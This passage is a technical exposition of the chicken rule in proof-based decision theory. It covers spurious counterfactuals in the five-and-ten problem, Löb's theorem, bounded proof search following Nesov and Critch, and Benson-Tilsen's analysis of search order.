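Suppose S proves "if A = 1 then U = 42". By Lemma 1, S also proves "if A = 1 then U = 1,000,000". U has only one value, so S proves A ≠ 1. The chicken rule then makes the agent return 1, so S has proved a falsehood. The same argument works for any other wrong payoff and for action 2. If S proved both A ≠ 1 and A ≠ 2, the agent would return whichever action it considered first, and S would still have proved a falsehood.

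So if S is sound, the agent completes step 1 without acting, finds payoffs of 1,000,000 and 1,000 in step 2, and returns 1.

One reader pointed out that a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem, without any proofs. Slepnev answered that his agent works correctly in many universes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, for example, S proves from the universe's code that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. The argument for Lemma 2 rules out any other payoffs, and the agent cooperates.

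Nesov used the step from two payoffs to A ≠ a before the chicken rule existed, in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). He observed that an agent that proves two different payoffs for an action can also prove that the action implies a contradiction, and wrote that this "normally can't happen". The chicken rule guarantees that it doesn't happen, provided that S is sound.

The rule also removes the need to separate what Slepnev calls "silly" counterfactuals from "serious" ones, because S then proves at most one payoff for each action. A reader suggested that a conditional is silly if disproving its antecedent takes a shorter proof than proving the conditional. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such criterion by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

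### Why consistency is not enough

Lemma 2 assumes that S is sound. Some of the comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* examine what happens under weaker assumptions. Let a be the action that step 1 considers first, let □ stand for provability in S, and suppose that S proves A ≠ a. Then:

1. S proves □(A ≠ a), because S can verify the proof.
2. S proves □(A ≠ a) → A = a, from the agent's code.
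3. S proves A = a, from lines 1 and 2, and so contradicts itself.

A consistent S therefore never proves A ≠ a if a is the first action the agent considers, but it can prove A ≠ b for a later action b. Let S be the consistent but unsound theory from the first section, PA plus the axiom that PA proves a contradiction. Since S contains PA, it proves that S itself proves everything, including A ≠ a. So S proves that the agent gets a "yes" to its first question and returns a, and therefore that A ≠ b.

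The oracle reports what S proves. It answers "no" to the first question, because S is consistent, and "yes" to the second, so the agent returns b regardless of what b pays. If an agent uses this theory in the five-and-ten universe and considers the ten first, it will carry out the chicken rule and take the five, which leaves it with five dollars less than if it had taken the ten.

### A threat that the agent never carries out

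If S is sound, the oracle answers "no" to every question in step 1, and the agent moves on without returning an action. The chicken rule still matters because it is part of the agent's code, and so affects what S can prove about the agent.

*A solution to spurious counterfactuals* (2023) independently rediscovered the rule and presented it as a threat to do the impossible. The post notes that the line with the rule never executes if PA is consistent, but that PA cannot prove its own consistency. It also includes a half-serious version for humans. A person walking by a lake considers ways to enjoy the park, including jumping in. They can reason as much as they like about what would follow if they jumped, but if they conclude outright that they won't jump, they have to jump. They therefore can't dismiss the idea at the start, and must think about what the swim would be like.

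The same distinction applies to the formal agent. Only a proof that the agent doesn't take an action triggers the rule, so a proof that the action is inferior isn't enough. PA easily proves that the five pays less than the ten, but this would make the agent take the five only if PA could go on to prove A ≠ 5. For that, PA would have to prove that the agent gets past step 1, which means proving that the oracle answers "no". A consistent PA can't prove this about any question, so it can't prove which action the agent takes, even though it can prove which one is better.

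The chicken rule forces exploration only in the sense that it prevents PA from proving A ≠ a, so A = a is consistent with PA for every action a. A learning agent explores by sometimes taking an action that looks bad, in case it has misjudged the action. *Musings on Exploration* attributes a similar motive to proof-based agents, since bad guesses about an action can persist if the agent never takes it. But Slepnev's agent never takes the worse action in order to learn about it.

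By the completeness theorem, each action then has a model of PA in which the agent takes it. In the five-and-ten universe, one of these models has A = 5 and U = 5, so PA cannot prove that taking the five gives any other payoff. In this model, the agent takes the five because some nonstandard number codes a "proof" that A ≠ 5, which triggers the chicken rule. *Musings on Exploration* warns that conditionals are not counterfactuals. On some problems, a strange reason like this for taking an action leads the agent to misjudge the action.

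### Why the agent doesn't just discard the action

A commenter suggested an alternative that might seem more natural, in which the agent ignores any action it can prove it won't take. The agent would skip step 1, find payoffs as before, and return the action with the highest payoff among those for which S doesn't prove A ≠ a.

Nesov objected that S determines this agent's decision. If S proves that the agent takes a particular action, the agent takes it, whatever the consequences. He called this fatalist decision-making, because the agent asks what it will do according to the laws of nature instead of what it should do.

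In the five-and-ten universe, an agent that discards every action PA proves it doesn't take will discard both actions. If PA proves A ≠ 10, the agent discards the ten and so doesn't take it. PA can verify this from the agent's code, so it proves □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10, and by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10. The same argument gives a proof of A ≠ 5, so the agent returns neither action. Both proofs are valid, and both conclusions are true. Under the chicken rule, a proof of A ≠ 10 would instead lead the agent to take the ten, so the premise that Löb's theorem needs is no longer available.

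### What S cannot prove about the agent

By Lemma 2, certain sentences have no proof in S. If S is consistent, it can't prove of any sentence that it has no proof in S, so S can't prove Lemma 2. Slepnev confirmed this when a reader asked.

The agent also returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, but S can't prove this either. If S proved A = 1, it would also prove A ≠ 2, and the chicken rule would apply. Proving that the agent returns 1 requires a theory that can prove S is sound. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is strong enough when S is PA. If the agent used ZFC as S, it would still return 1 if ZFC is sound, but the proof would have to assume that soundness.

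Any theory that proves A = 1 also proves A ≠ 2, and therefore proves that taking both boxes yields any payoff, however large. So for someone who reasons in ZFC about an agent that uses PA, every conditional about taking both boxes is provable. One commenter argued that this undermines the result, because the agent would then take both boxes. But these proofs don't affect the agent, because it asks the oracle only about proofs in PA. The rule protects the agent's own comparison of its actions. An outside observer who has already worked out what the agent does can't use the rule to say what the other action would have paid.

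The rule prevents the agent's own theory from proving which action the agent will take, which is why Benson-Tilsen complains that the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge.

### Optimality relative to a theory

Slepnev claims that the agent is optimal relative to its formal system: if S proves a payoff for every action, the agent returns the action with the highest proven payoff. This definition of optimality is unambiguous because a sound S proves only one payoff for each action. The definition depends only on what S proves, not on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so it works even though a deterministic agent in a deterministic universe takes only one action.

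We can check a proved payoff against what happens only if the agent takes that action. In Newcomb's problem, the agent gets 1,000,000, as S proved it would. It never takes both boxes, so "if A = 2 then U = 1,000" is true only because its antecedent is false. We accept it as the right counterfactual because it follows from the universe's code in the way we would expect, and because S proves no other payoff for A = 2. Slepnev says that the definition matches our intuitions, but that is a judgement about examples like this one, and the lemmas don't establish it for universes in general.

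The oracle means that nobody can run the agent, but this matters less if the agent serves as a definition. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle in a closely related agent, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst, because the algorithm is meant to define what choosing the best action means. They see a more serious limitation in the fact that the algorithm can identify the best action only if there is a proof that the action leads to a good outcome. Such a proof may not exist if the environment is random, or if other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

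### Universes in which the agent breaks down

Slepnev's agent gives up if there is an action for which S proves no payoff.

Suppose the ten-dollar bill is replaced by a lottery ticket that pays 0 or 20, depending on a coin toss about which S has no information. S can prove neither that taking the ticket yields 0 nor that it yields 20, so the agent breaks down, even though S proves that the other action yields 5.

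A commenter proposed a less drastic rule: if at least one action has a provable positive payoff, the agent treats any action without a provable payoff as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was uncomfortable calling the resulting agent optimal. For example, it would value the lottery ticket at 0 and take the five, even though the ticket is worth 10 on average if the coin is fair.

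Slepnev intended the universes in which the agent doesn't break down to correspond roughly to "fair" decision problems, in which the agent's action alone determines the payoff, but he admitted he had no strong argument that they do. His example of an unfair problem is a universe that rewards the agent for having a particular algorithm, regardless of what the algorithm returns. He didn't think such problems made good tests, because one can construct them to punish any decision theory.

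Other unfair problems are harder to dismiss. A commenter gave the example of a cure for death, where fewer people die if the agent finds it sooner. The payoff depends on how long the agent takes to decide as well as on what it decides. Slepnev said work on such problems would be very welcome.

Games between different agents are also difficult. One reader asked how the agent would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that cooperates only if the agent makes the same move. Slepnev took this to mean that the opponent cooperates if S proves that the two moves are the same. He first argued that his agent would break down and the opponent would defect, but the reader found a fatal mistake in the argument, and the discussion didn't settle the question. According to another comment, the game is trivial between identical programs with identical payoffs and moderately difficult between different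 programs, but when the payoffs also differ, "we have no foothold at all".

### Nesov's second thoughts

Nesov at first thought that the rule also answered the more general question of what a counterfactual world is, which philosophers and logicians had long struggled with. For any sound theory S that describes the actual world, the chicken rule makes S consistent with each of the agent's possible actions. Adding A = a to S then gives a consistent theory of what follows from a, even if the agent doesn't take a, and this theory could describe a counterfactual world.

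He soon wrote, in a reply to his own comment, that the construction was less interesting than he had suspected. One can get much the same result without the chicken rule by replacing the agent with a program whose output S can't determine, but which a stronger theory proves equivalent to the agent. For example, the program D from the first section could replace a program that always returns 10, and PA would then prove only the right payoff for taking the five.

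However, whoever makes the replacement must know where the agent is. Take a program that always returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, and an opaque version that returns 2 if the oracle reports that PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, and otherwise returns 1. The universe calls the program once for the prediction and once for the choice. If we put the opaque version in both places, PA proves that taking both boxes yields 1,000. If we use it only for the choice, PA proves that the predictor fills the second box and that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, which is how a causal decision theorist would see the problem. To get the first answer, we have to recognise the prediction as another run of the agent. But the construction was supposed to work out where the agent is and how the world depends on it, so, as Nesov put it, if we can find all the agent's instances, "we've already solved the problem!"

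No one needs to find the copies of an agent that contains the chicken rule, because the agent's own code makes every run of it opaque to S. Nesov considered this possibility and described it as formalizing free will by means of an act of free will that remains mysterious. He didn't see how to do the same for an agent whose code we can't change. His reservation therefore doesn't affect Slepnev's result about the agent, but it counts against using the rule as a general account of counterfactuals.

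A few months later, Nesov (2012), in *Consequentialist formal systems*, tried changing the conditionals instead of the agent. He replaced "if A = a then U = u" with "if S proves A = a, then U = u". A proof of A ≠ a no longer shows that the antecedent is false, because S can't prove that A = a has no proof, so the usual way of proving a spurious conditional no longer works. But a reader showed that the axioms he built on these conditionals break down for any statement that S can easily disprove, and Nesov added a note to the post saying that he wasn't sure what could be salvaged.

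## The chicken rule for agents with limited proof search

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asks an oracle whether PA proves A ≠ a. An agent without an oracle would have to search for the proof itself, and if there is no proof, the search never ends. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) describes a version of the chicken rule that an ordinary program can follow, because the program stops searching after a fixed number of steps.

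Nesov starts from the halting problem. Suppose a "universal predictor" could tell whether any given program halts. A program could then run the predictor on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts, so no such predictor can exist. An agent can use the same trick against predictors that do exist, including its own proof search, if it has enough computing power to run the predictor and then act. Nesov calls this the diagonal step.

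An agent without an oracle can't keep its decision unprovable forever. PA proves the output of any ordinary program that halts, so if the agent takes the ten, PA proves A ≠ 5 and also proves spurious payoffs for taking the five. The best the agent can do is decide before its search reaches those proofs.

### How far the agent has to look

In the five-and-ten universe, the two genuine payoffs have short proofs that use only the universe's code and don't depend on how the agent works. Let L be the length of the longer proof. An agent that examines proofs in order of length will find both within the N steps it takes to examine every proof of length up to L, and can then decide.

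Nesov's finite diagonal step comes before this comparison. The agent runs its proof search for a fixed number of steps M and contradicts any prediction of its own action. He describes the agent in words, but it could look like this:

```
A():
    1. run the proof search for M steps:
           if it proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a at once
    2. run the proof search again from the start:
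           for each action a, record the first payoff u for which
           it proves "if A() = a then U() = u"
           stop when every action has a payoff
    3. return the action with the highest recorded payoff
```

Setting M equal to N keeps the agent from predicting its action before it decides, but the agent could still accept a spurious payoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the genuine proofs take 200 symbols each, so L = 200, and a spurious proof of "if A = 10 then U = 0" takes 150. Combining this in PA with the genuine proof of "if A = 10 then U = 10" proves A ≠ 10. If the last few steps take 20 symbols, the combined proof takes 150 + 200 + 20 = 370 symbols.

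An agent that looks for predictions only among proofs of up to 200 symbols never finds the combined proof. It goes on to step 2, where it records a payoff of 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five. There is no contradiction, because A ≠ 10 is both provable and true.

Now suppose the agent looks for predictions among proofs of up to 420 symbols, which is 2L + 20. It would find the proof of A ≠ 10 and take the ten. PA would then have proved a falsehood, so the spurious proof can't exist. The same argument rules out every spurious payoff with a proof of 200 symbols or fewer, because combining that proof with a genuine one takes at most 420 symbols. Longer spurious proofs may exist, but the agent decides before it would reach them. M must therefore cover all proofs up to slightly more than 2L symbols.

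Nesov assumes that the agent's theory is sound, but for this agent consistency is enough. If the agent found a proof of A ≠ a in step 1 and returned a, PA would also prove A = a, because the agent is an ordinary program. PA would then be inconsistent.

The chicken step does not prevent conditional predictions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can prevent short proofs that it cooperates and still prove that its opponent cooperates if the agent does. Nesov points out that cooperation depends on these conditional proofs, so an agent that made itself unpredictable in every respect would do worse.

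### The cost of knowing L

The designer of the finite version has to know L, or at least an upper bound on it, before the agent runs, whereas the oracle agent needs no information about proof lengths. This is easy in the five-and-ten universe, where anyone can write out the genuine proofs. It is harder in a universe like the one cousin_it described, where a long computation lengthens the genuine proof but not the spurious one. If the genuine proof about the ten grew from 200 symbols to 5,000, the proof of A ≠ 10 in the example would grow to 5,170, and an agent that stopped checking at 420 would again take the five.

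Overestimating L is safe but requires much more computation. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are about 10^200 texts of up to 200 symbols and about 10^420 of up to 420. So no physical computer could finish running the agent by brute force, even though it is an ordinary program.

A commenter called endoself objected that the threshold is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen the proofs about the agent, including the genuine ones. There might then be agents for which no threshold is high enough. Nesov agreed that this was possible. In his example L doesn't depend on the threshold, but in general the designer needs an L that remains an upper bound after M has been chosen to match it.

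Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the genuine proofs take 100 + m/2 symbols, where m is the length of the longest proofs that the agent checks in step 1. The agent then needs m ≥ 2(100 + m/2) + 20 = m + 220, which is impossible, so the method fails. If the genuine proofs take only 100 + m/4 symbols, the requirement is m ≥ 220 + m/2, and m = 440 is enough. The method can work when genuine proofs grow with m, provided that they grow less than half as fast.

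### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

The agent that took the five did so because of Löb's theorem, in which the box stands for provability by a proof of any length. An agent with a limited search, such as one that examines proofs of up to a million symbols, won't respond to a longer proof. PA therefore can't prove that the agent will find a proof whenever one exists, and the derivation fails at its first line. So one might hope that such an agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

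Löb's theorem cannot be adapted to an agent with limited proof search just by replacing provability with bounded provability. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof in PA of at most k symbols". For an agent with limit k, PA proves □ₖP → P, where P is again the spurious sentence that ranks the five above the ten. But for a fixed k, PA proves this conditional for every sentence, including 2 + 2 = 5. There are only finitely many texts of at most k symbols, so PA can prove case by case that none of them is a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, which makes the antecedent false. If a proof of □ₖP → P were enough to guarantee a proof of P, PA would prove 2 + 2 = 5.

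Andrew Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, avoids the difficulty by dealing with all limits at once. He takes a formula p(k) that makes a claim about a number k, and a function f that gives the limit on proof length for each k:

**Suppose PA proves, in a single proof for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) holds. Then there is a number K such that PA proves that p(k) holds for all k greater than K.**

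The sentence 2 + 2 = 5 no longer causes a problem. To prove the premise for it, PA would have to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof of any length, which PA can't do if it is consistent.

The theorem requires a proof system that can write a number k in roughly log k symbols, as in binary notation, and can use abbreviations. The function f must be computable and grow fast enough. The required growth rate depends on what Critch calls the proof expansion function, which bounds the number of symbols needed to prove in PA that a proof of a given length exists. He expects this bound to be roughly proportional to the length of the original proof in real theorem provers. In that case f only has to outgrow every multiple of log k, which f(k) = k easily does.

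The proof follows Löb's, with a count of symbols at every step. Löb used a sentence B that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Critch uses a formula ψ(k) that amounts to "if this formula has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. The same steps as before then prove ψ(k) for all sufficiently large k. This general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, mostly to write k down. When k is large, the resulting proof fits within g(k) symbols, so the antecedent of ψ(k) is true and p(k) follows. When k is small, the proof may not fit, so the theorem has a threshold K, which it guarantees exists but doesn't specify.

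Let Aₖ be the agent that takes the five if it finds a proof, within a limit of k symbols, that the five pays more, and let P(k) be the spurious sentence about Aₖ. If Aₖ finds a proof of P(k), it takes the five, which makes P(k) true. PA can prove this for all k at once, so by Critch's theorem it proves P(k) for every k above the threshold. In this universe P(k) is true only if the agent takes the five, so every version of the agent with a high enough limit takes the five, as the unlimited one does.

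Critch's main application is to FairBot. A FairBot that searches for proofs of up to k symbols cooperates with its copy if k is large enough. He reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to guess the outcome, and that all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Most expected each program to wait for the other until the search ran out.

In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch says that several people had told him they expected the result, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious. Pavel Pudlák had already studied how long a proof must be to show that a theory has no contradiction up to a given length, but that work didn't quite apply because agents like FairBot often refer to the lengths of the proofs written about them. Critch concludes that infinite computing power isn't the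 cause of these agents' strange behaviour.

A limit on the search is therefore no substitute for the chicken rule. The rule blocks the bounded argument just as it blocks the original, provided that the agent looks for predictions far enough beyond k.

Critch also supplies a detail that Nesov's estimate of 2L leaves informal. Given an a-symbol proof of "if p then q" and a b-symbol proof of p, there is a proof of q with a + b + c symbols, where c is the same for all sentences p and q because the system can abbreviate long ones. Deriving A ≠ 10 from two conflicting payoffs takes a few such combinations, so they add little length even when the programs involved are long.

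### A search that sets its own limit

The 2023 post that presented the chicken rule as a threat to do the impossible also describes an agent that needs neither an oracle nor knowledge of L. Taking the actions one at a time, the agent examines proofs in order of length until it finds a payoff for the current action a, finishes the proofs of that length, and moves on to the next action. If it finds a proof of A ≠ a along the way, it immediately returns a. The author calls this Rosser's trick, after the device Barkley Rosser used in 1936 to prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem assuming only consistency.

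Suppose the shortest proof of any payoff for a takes n symbols. If PA is consistent, no proof of A ≠ a can take n symbols or fewer, because the agent would find it and return a. The agent can't derive a spurious payoff for a from a proof of A ≠ a, since it would return a as soon as it found that proof. The author suggests that, for extra safety, the agent could keep looking for proofs of A ≠ a up to n + 100 symbols long.

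This is a weaker guarantee than Nesov's. In the example with invented numbers, the agent finds the spurious payoff for the ten at 150 symbols and stops, or continues to 250 with the extra margin. The proof of A ≠ 10 takes 370, so the agent misses it. The author acknowledges that the agent can still accept a spurious payoff if its proof is shorter than any proof by way of A ≠ a. To prevent this, the agent would have to search far enough to combine the spurious proof with the genuine one, but when it stops, it doesn't know how long the genuine one is. Nesov's guarantee still requires a bound on L.

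In the comments, Nesov identified the idea as the chicken rule. The discussion also covered a formulation in provability logic that needs no explicit rule, and using the bounded version of Löb's theorem to avoid needing an oracle. The author replied that giving the programs an oracle had seemed a bit like cheating, and was pleased to learn of a paper on how long the search has to be.

### Proofs about correlates of the choice

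Chris Leong, in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, objects that an agent might never prove anything about its choice and still go wrong. He imagines an agent that pictures a number immediately before choosing it, and at no other time. We prove from scans of the agent's brain that it will picture a 5, without first proving that it will take the five. We can also prove that if it takes the ten, it will have pictured a 10. If it takes the ten, it therefore pictures both a 5 and a 10, which is a contradiction, so we can prove that the ten has any payoff we like. Leong says that the chicken rule doesn't prevent this, because the proofs are about correlates of the choice and the rule responds only to proofs about the choice itself.

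But if PA proves both that the agent pictures only a 5 and that it would picture a 10 if it took the ten, then PA also proves A ≠ 10 in a few more steps. The oracle agent checks whether any proof of A ≠ 10 exists, even one nobody set out to find, so it would take the ten. It would then picture a 10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. A sound PA therefore can't prove both facts about this agent. The second is part of the agent's description, so PA can't prove that the agent will picture a 5.

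An outside observer's proofs from the scans don't affect the agent, because it consults only its own theory. If the designer adds the scan results to that theory as axioms, and they imply that the agent pictures a 5, the agent will take the ten and make the axioms false. The enlarged theory is therefore unsound, so the guarantee for the oracle agent doesn't cover it.

For an agent with a limited search, the answer depends on the limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that proving what the agent pictures takes 300 symbols, proving the link between the ten and picturing a 10 takes 100, and the last steps take 20. Then A ≠ 10 has a proof of 420 symbols, and a spurious payoff for the ten has a proof of about the same length. If the genuine proofs take 500 symbols, the agent will reach the spurious payoff first. An agent that stops looking for predictions at 400 symbols misses the proof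 of A ≠ 10, so Leong's objection holds for it. An agent that searches as far as Nesov's rule requires (1,020 symbols here) would find that proof and take the ten, contradicting it. The two proofs about the picture therefore can't both exist for that agent.

A commenter under Leong's post found the set-up puzzling for a related reason. They expected two possible worlds, one in which the agent pictures and chooses 5 and one in which it pictures and chooses 10, with no world in which it pictures both. The chicken rule gives the oracle agent something close to this. In any model of PA where the agent takes the ten, it has also pictured a 10.

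Leong's second example replaces the mental picture with a perfect predictor. We prove that the predictor has predicted the agent will take the five, and that it would have predicted the ten if the agent were going to take it. The same reply applies, because these facts also imply A ≠ 10.

Nesov had considered applying the diagonal step to a predictor directly. In his example, a powerful agent faces Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor that it could simulate. If the agent works out what the predictor has done, it will take both boxes either way, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. Nesov proposed that the predictor should fill the box only if it proves that the agent takes one box, and that the agent should take both boxes if it proves within M steps that the box is full. A sound predictor would then fill the box only if the agent couldn't find that out within M steps. Wei Dai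 objected that a powerful agent would find out by simulating the predictor. Nesov answered that the agent is meant to decide early, before it has run the simulation. He listed proving that the scheme works as an open problem. Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov tentatively suggested that it might try this with as many facts as possible.

Leong also complains more generally that the rule is a hack, because it identifies one contradiction to avoid but doesn't define how to construct a counterfactual. The reply about correlates doesn't address this complaint. With a large enough M, the agent finds only one payoff for each action before it decides, and in the five-and-ten universe that payoff is the one we expect. But neither the rule nor the choice of M explains why a provable payoff should be what the agent would have received if it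 had acted differently.

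## Agents that know the order in which they search

If the chicken rule is a hack, as Leong complains, a designer might look for a less arbitrary way to keep spurious payoffs out, such as changing the order of the search. An agent that checks whether the ten pays 10 before it checks whether the ten pays 0 seems less likely to accept the wrong answer. In 2014, Benson-Tilsen studied how such agents behave when they know their own search order. He concluded that the only order that guarantees the best result amounts to playing chicken.

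*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* identified a gap in the Löbian argument that an agent's knowledge of its search order can fill. To conclude that the agent takes the five, PA must show that the agent finds the proof of a spurious payoff for the ten before it finds a proof of any other payoff for the ten. Benson-Tilsen points out that PA can't always show this, since otherwise the agent could prove in the same way that it takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent. The argument does work for an agent that knows it will try the payoff 0 first for the ten, so that agent takes the five.

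### The agent and its universe

The agent has a provability oracle but no chicken rule. It has a list of possible payoffs for each action and goes through each list in a fixed order:

```
A():
    for each action a:
        for each possible payoff u, in the order listed for a:
            if PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u":
                record u for a, and go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest recorded payoff
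      (if there is a tie, the tied action that comes last)
```

Here, "order" means the order in which the agent queries the oracle, so proof length doesn't matter. With an oracle, the agent finds a proof whenever one exists, which closes the gap in the Löbian argument.

Benson-Tilsen makes two assumptions about the universe. The first is that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, so any two programs that take the same action get the same payoff. An action's true payoff is what any program taking it would get, so it is defined even if this agent never takes the action. The second assumption is that the universe is transparent, which means that PA proves the true payoff of every action. The agent's search for each action therefore always ends, even if the list of possible payoffs is infinite. The five-and-ten universe meets both conditions.

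Given the first assumption, an easier way to evaluate an action is to run the universe with another program that takes that action and see what happens. Benson-Tilsen concedes that this would give the correct payoffs. He studies the harder method because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction, and such agents have to reason about what follows from their own output.

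### Why only two payoffs matter

For each action a, let f(a) be the first payoff the agent tries and u(a) the true payoff. The agent records either f(a) or u(a), however long the list of payoffs for a is (Lemma 4.1 of the report).

PA proves "if A = a then U = u(a)", so the agent stops at u(a) unless it has stopped earlier. Suppose it stops earlier, at some other payoff v. Then PA proves two different payoffs for a, so PA also proves A ≠ a. It follows that PA proves every payoff for a, including f(a), so the agent must have stopped at its first question.

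The agent therefore records f(a) if PA proves A ≠ a, and u(a) if it doesn't. The payoffs in the middle of the list never affect what the agent records. PA also proves the lemma, so the lemma is available in the agent's own theory for reasoning about what the agent will record.

### Which action the agent takes

To predict the agent's choice, we need to compare the payoffs it might record. Let x be a payoff recorded for one action and y a payoff recorded for another. Write x ≻ y if x wins the comparison, which happens if x is larger, or if they are equal and the action with x comes later in the list of actions. Benson-Tilsen then defines three relations:

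- Action a is **above** action b if u(a) ≻ u(b). In other words, a is truly the better action, with ties going to the later one. If a is not above b, it is **below** b.
- Action a **dominates** b if u(a) ≻ f(b) and f(a) ≻ f(b). If the agent records the first-tried payoff for b, then a beats b whichever of its own two payoffs the agent records.
- Action a is **safe** if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

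His Theorem 4.5 is that exactly one action is safe, and the agent takes it.

Suppose the agent takes a. PA is sound, so it doesn't prove A ≠ a, and the agent records u(a).

No action b below a can dominate a. Suppose one did. If PA proved A ≠ a, the agent would record f(a) for a and either f(b) or u(b) for b. Both values for b exceed f(a), so the agent would not take a. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □(A ≠ a) → A ≠ a. By Löb's theorem, it then proves A ≠ a, which is false.

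Suppose a fails to dominate some action b above it. The agent can't have recorded u(b), because u(b) would have beaten u(a). It therefore recorded f(b), and u(a) ≻ f(b) because the agent took a. Since a doesn't dominate b, the other half of the definition must fail, so f(b) ≻ f(a). The agent recorded f(b) because a proof exists, and PA can verify that proof. PA can therefore show that if it proves A ≠ a, the agent records f(a) and f(b) and doesn't take a. Löb's theorem again gives a proof of the false sentence A ≠ a.

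So the action a that the agent takes is the only safe action. Any action above a is unsafe because a dominates it from below, and any action below a is unsafe because it does not dominate a.

For example, suppose three actions have true payoffs of 20, 10 and 5, and the agent first tries 0, 8 and 12 respectively. The second action dominates the first, because 10 and 8 are both more than 0. The third doesn't dominate the second, because its true payoff of 5 is less than 8. The second action is therefore safe, and the agent takes it and gets 10 instead of 20.

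When there are many actions, one pass through the list is enough to find the safe one. The pass compares the first two actions, keeps the one that would be safe if only those two were available, compares it with the third, and so on. The abstract that MIRI posted with the report in October 2014 presents the result as an algorithm that predicts the agent's behaviour. An observer who knows the true payoffs and the payoffs the agent tries first can make this prediction without an oracle.

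### Five-and-ten under different search orders

If the five is listed first and the ten second, the ten is above the five, so the agent takes the five exactly when the five dominates the ten. This happens when the first payoff tried for the ten is less than both 5 and the first payoff tried for the five. An equal payoff isn't enough, because the agent breaks ties in favor of the ten.

The table gives the outcome for several search orders, along with what the agent ends up recording.

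| First tried for the five | First tried for the ten | Recorded for the five | Recorded for the ten | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | five |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | five |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | ten |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | ten |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | ten |

If 0, 5 and 10 are the only possible payoffs, there are nine pairs of first-tried payoffs, and only the pairs in the top two rows lead the agent to take the five.

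In the second row, the agent first tries 10 for the five and 0 for the ten. PA proves each of the following lines.

1. If □(A ≠ 10), then PA proves "if A = 10 then U = 0", because the antecedent is provably false.
2. If □(A ≠ 10), then the oracle answers "yes" to the agent's first question about the ten, and the agent records 0 for it.
3. The agent records 10 or 5 for the five, by the lemma.
4. If □(A ≠ 10), then A = 5, because 10 and 5 are both more than 0.
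5. □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10, from line 4.
6. A ≠ 10, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

So the agent takes the five, and by line 2 it records 0 for the ten. For the five, it first checks whether PA proves a payoff of 10. If PA did, it would also prove A ≠ 5, which is false, so the check fails and the agent then records 5. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.

In the third row, the agent takes the ten, but only by luck. If PA proves A ≠ 5, the agent records 0 for the five. It records at least as much for the ten, and ties go to the ten, so it takes the ten. PA therefore proves □(A ≠ 5) → A ≠ 5, and by Löb's theorem it also proves A ≠ 5. The same kind of argument led to the bad outcome in the second row. If we list the ten first, ties go to the five, and the argument shows that the agent takes the five. An agent with two actions that tries the lowest possible payoff first for both will always take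 the one listed second.

In the fourth row, the agent records 10 for the ten in any case, because its first guess is the true payoff. Nothing it could record for the five is higher, and ties go to the ten, so PA proves that the agent takes the ten. PA therefore also proves A ≠ 5 and every payoff for the five, so the agent records a spurious 10 for the five. The tie rule then picks the ten, so the agent chooses correctly despite its false estimate for the five.

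### Why the highest payoff has to come first

In practice, the designer must fix the search order before knowing each action's payoff. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks which orders guarantee the best result in every universe of this kind, given only the list of actions and the set of possible payoffs. According to his Corollary 4.6, the only such strategy is to try the highest possible payoff first for every action. If there is no highest payoff, the agent first tries ∞, a formal symbol that counts as larger than any number.

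Lower first guesses are risky. Let a be the action whose first-tried payoff, f(a), is lower than that of every other action, and suppose f(a) is less than some possible payoff y. In some universe, another action b pays y. There, b dominates a because y and f(b) both exceed f(a), so the agent never takes a, even though a might pay far more than y.

Suppose that any whole number is a possible payoff, and that a designer who expects small payoffs has the agent try 1,000 first for both actions. The agent then faces a universe where the first action yields 1,000,000 and the second yields 2,000. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the first action, the agent would record 1,000 for it and at least 1,000 for the second, and would take the second because of the tie rule. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent doesn't take the first action, so the agent takes the second and gets only 2,000.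 Raising the first guess to 10,000 doesn't prevent this failure, though it then takes larger payoffs to produce it.

If the agent tries ∞ first, it asks the oracle whether PA proves "if A = a then U = ∞". The universe never pays ∞, and PA proves this, so PA proves that conditional exactly when it proves A ≠ a. The agent's first query about each action is therefore equivalent to the chicken rule's check. If the answer is ever "yes", the agent records ∞ for that action and then takes an action with ∞ recorded, because ∞ exceeds every true payoff. As with the chicken rule, this can't happen if PA is sound, so all the answers are "no", the agent records only true payoffs, and it takes the best action. The search order thus implements the chicken rule without a separate line of code. Modal UDT does the same by searching from the best outcome downwards.

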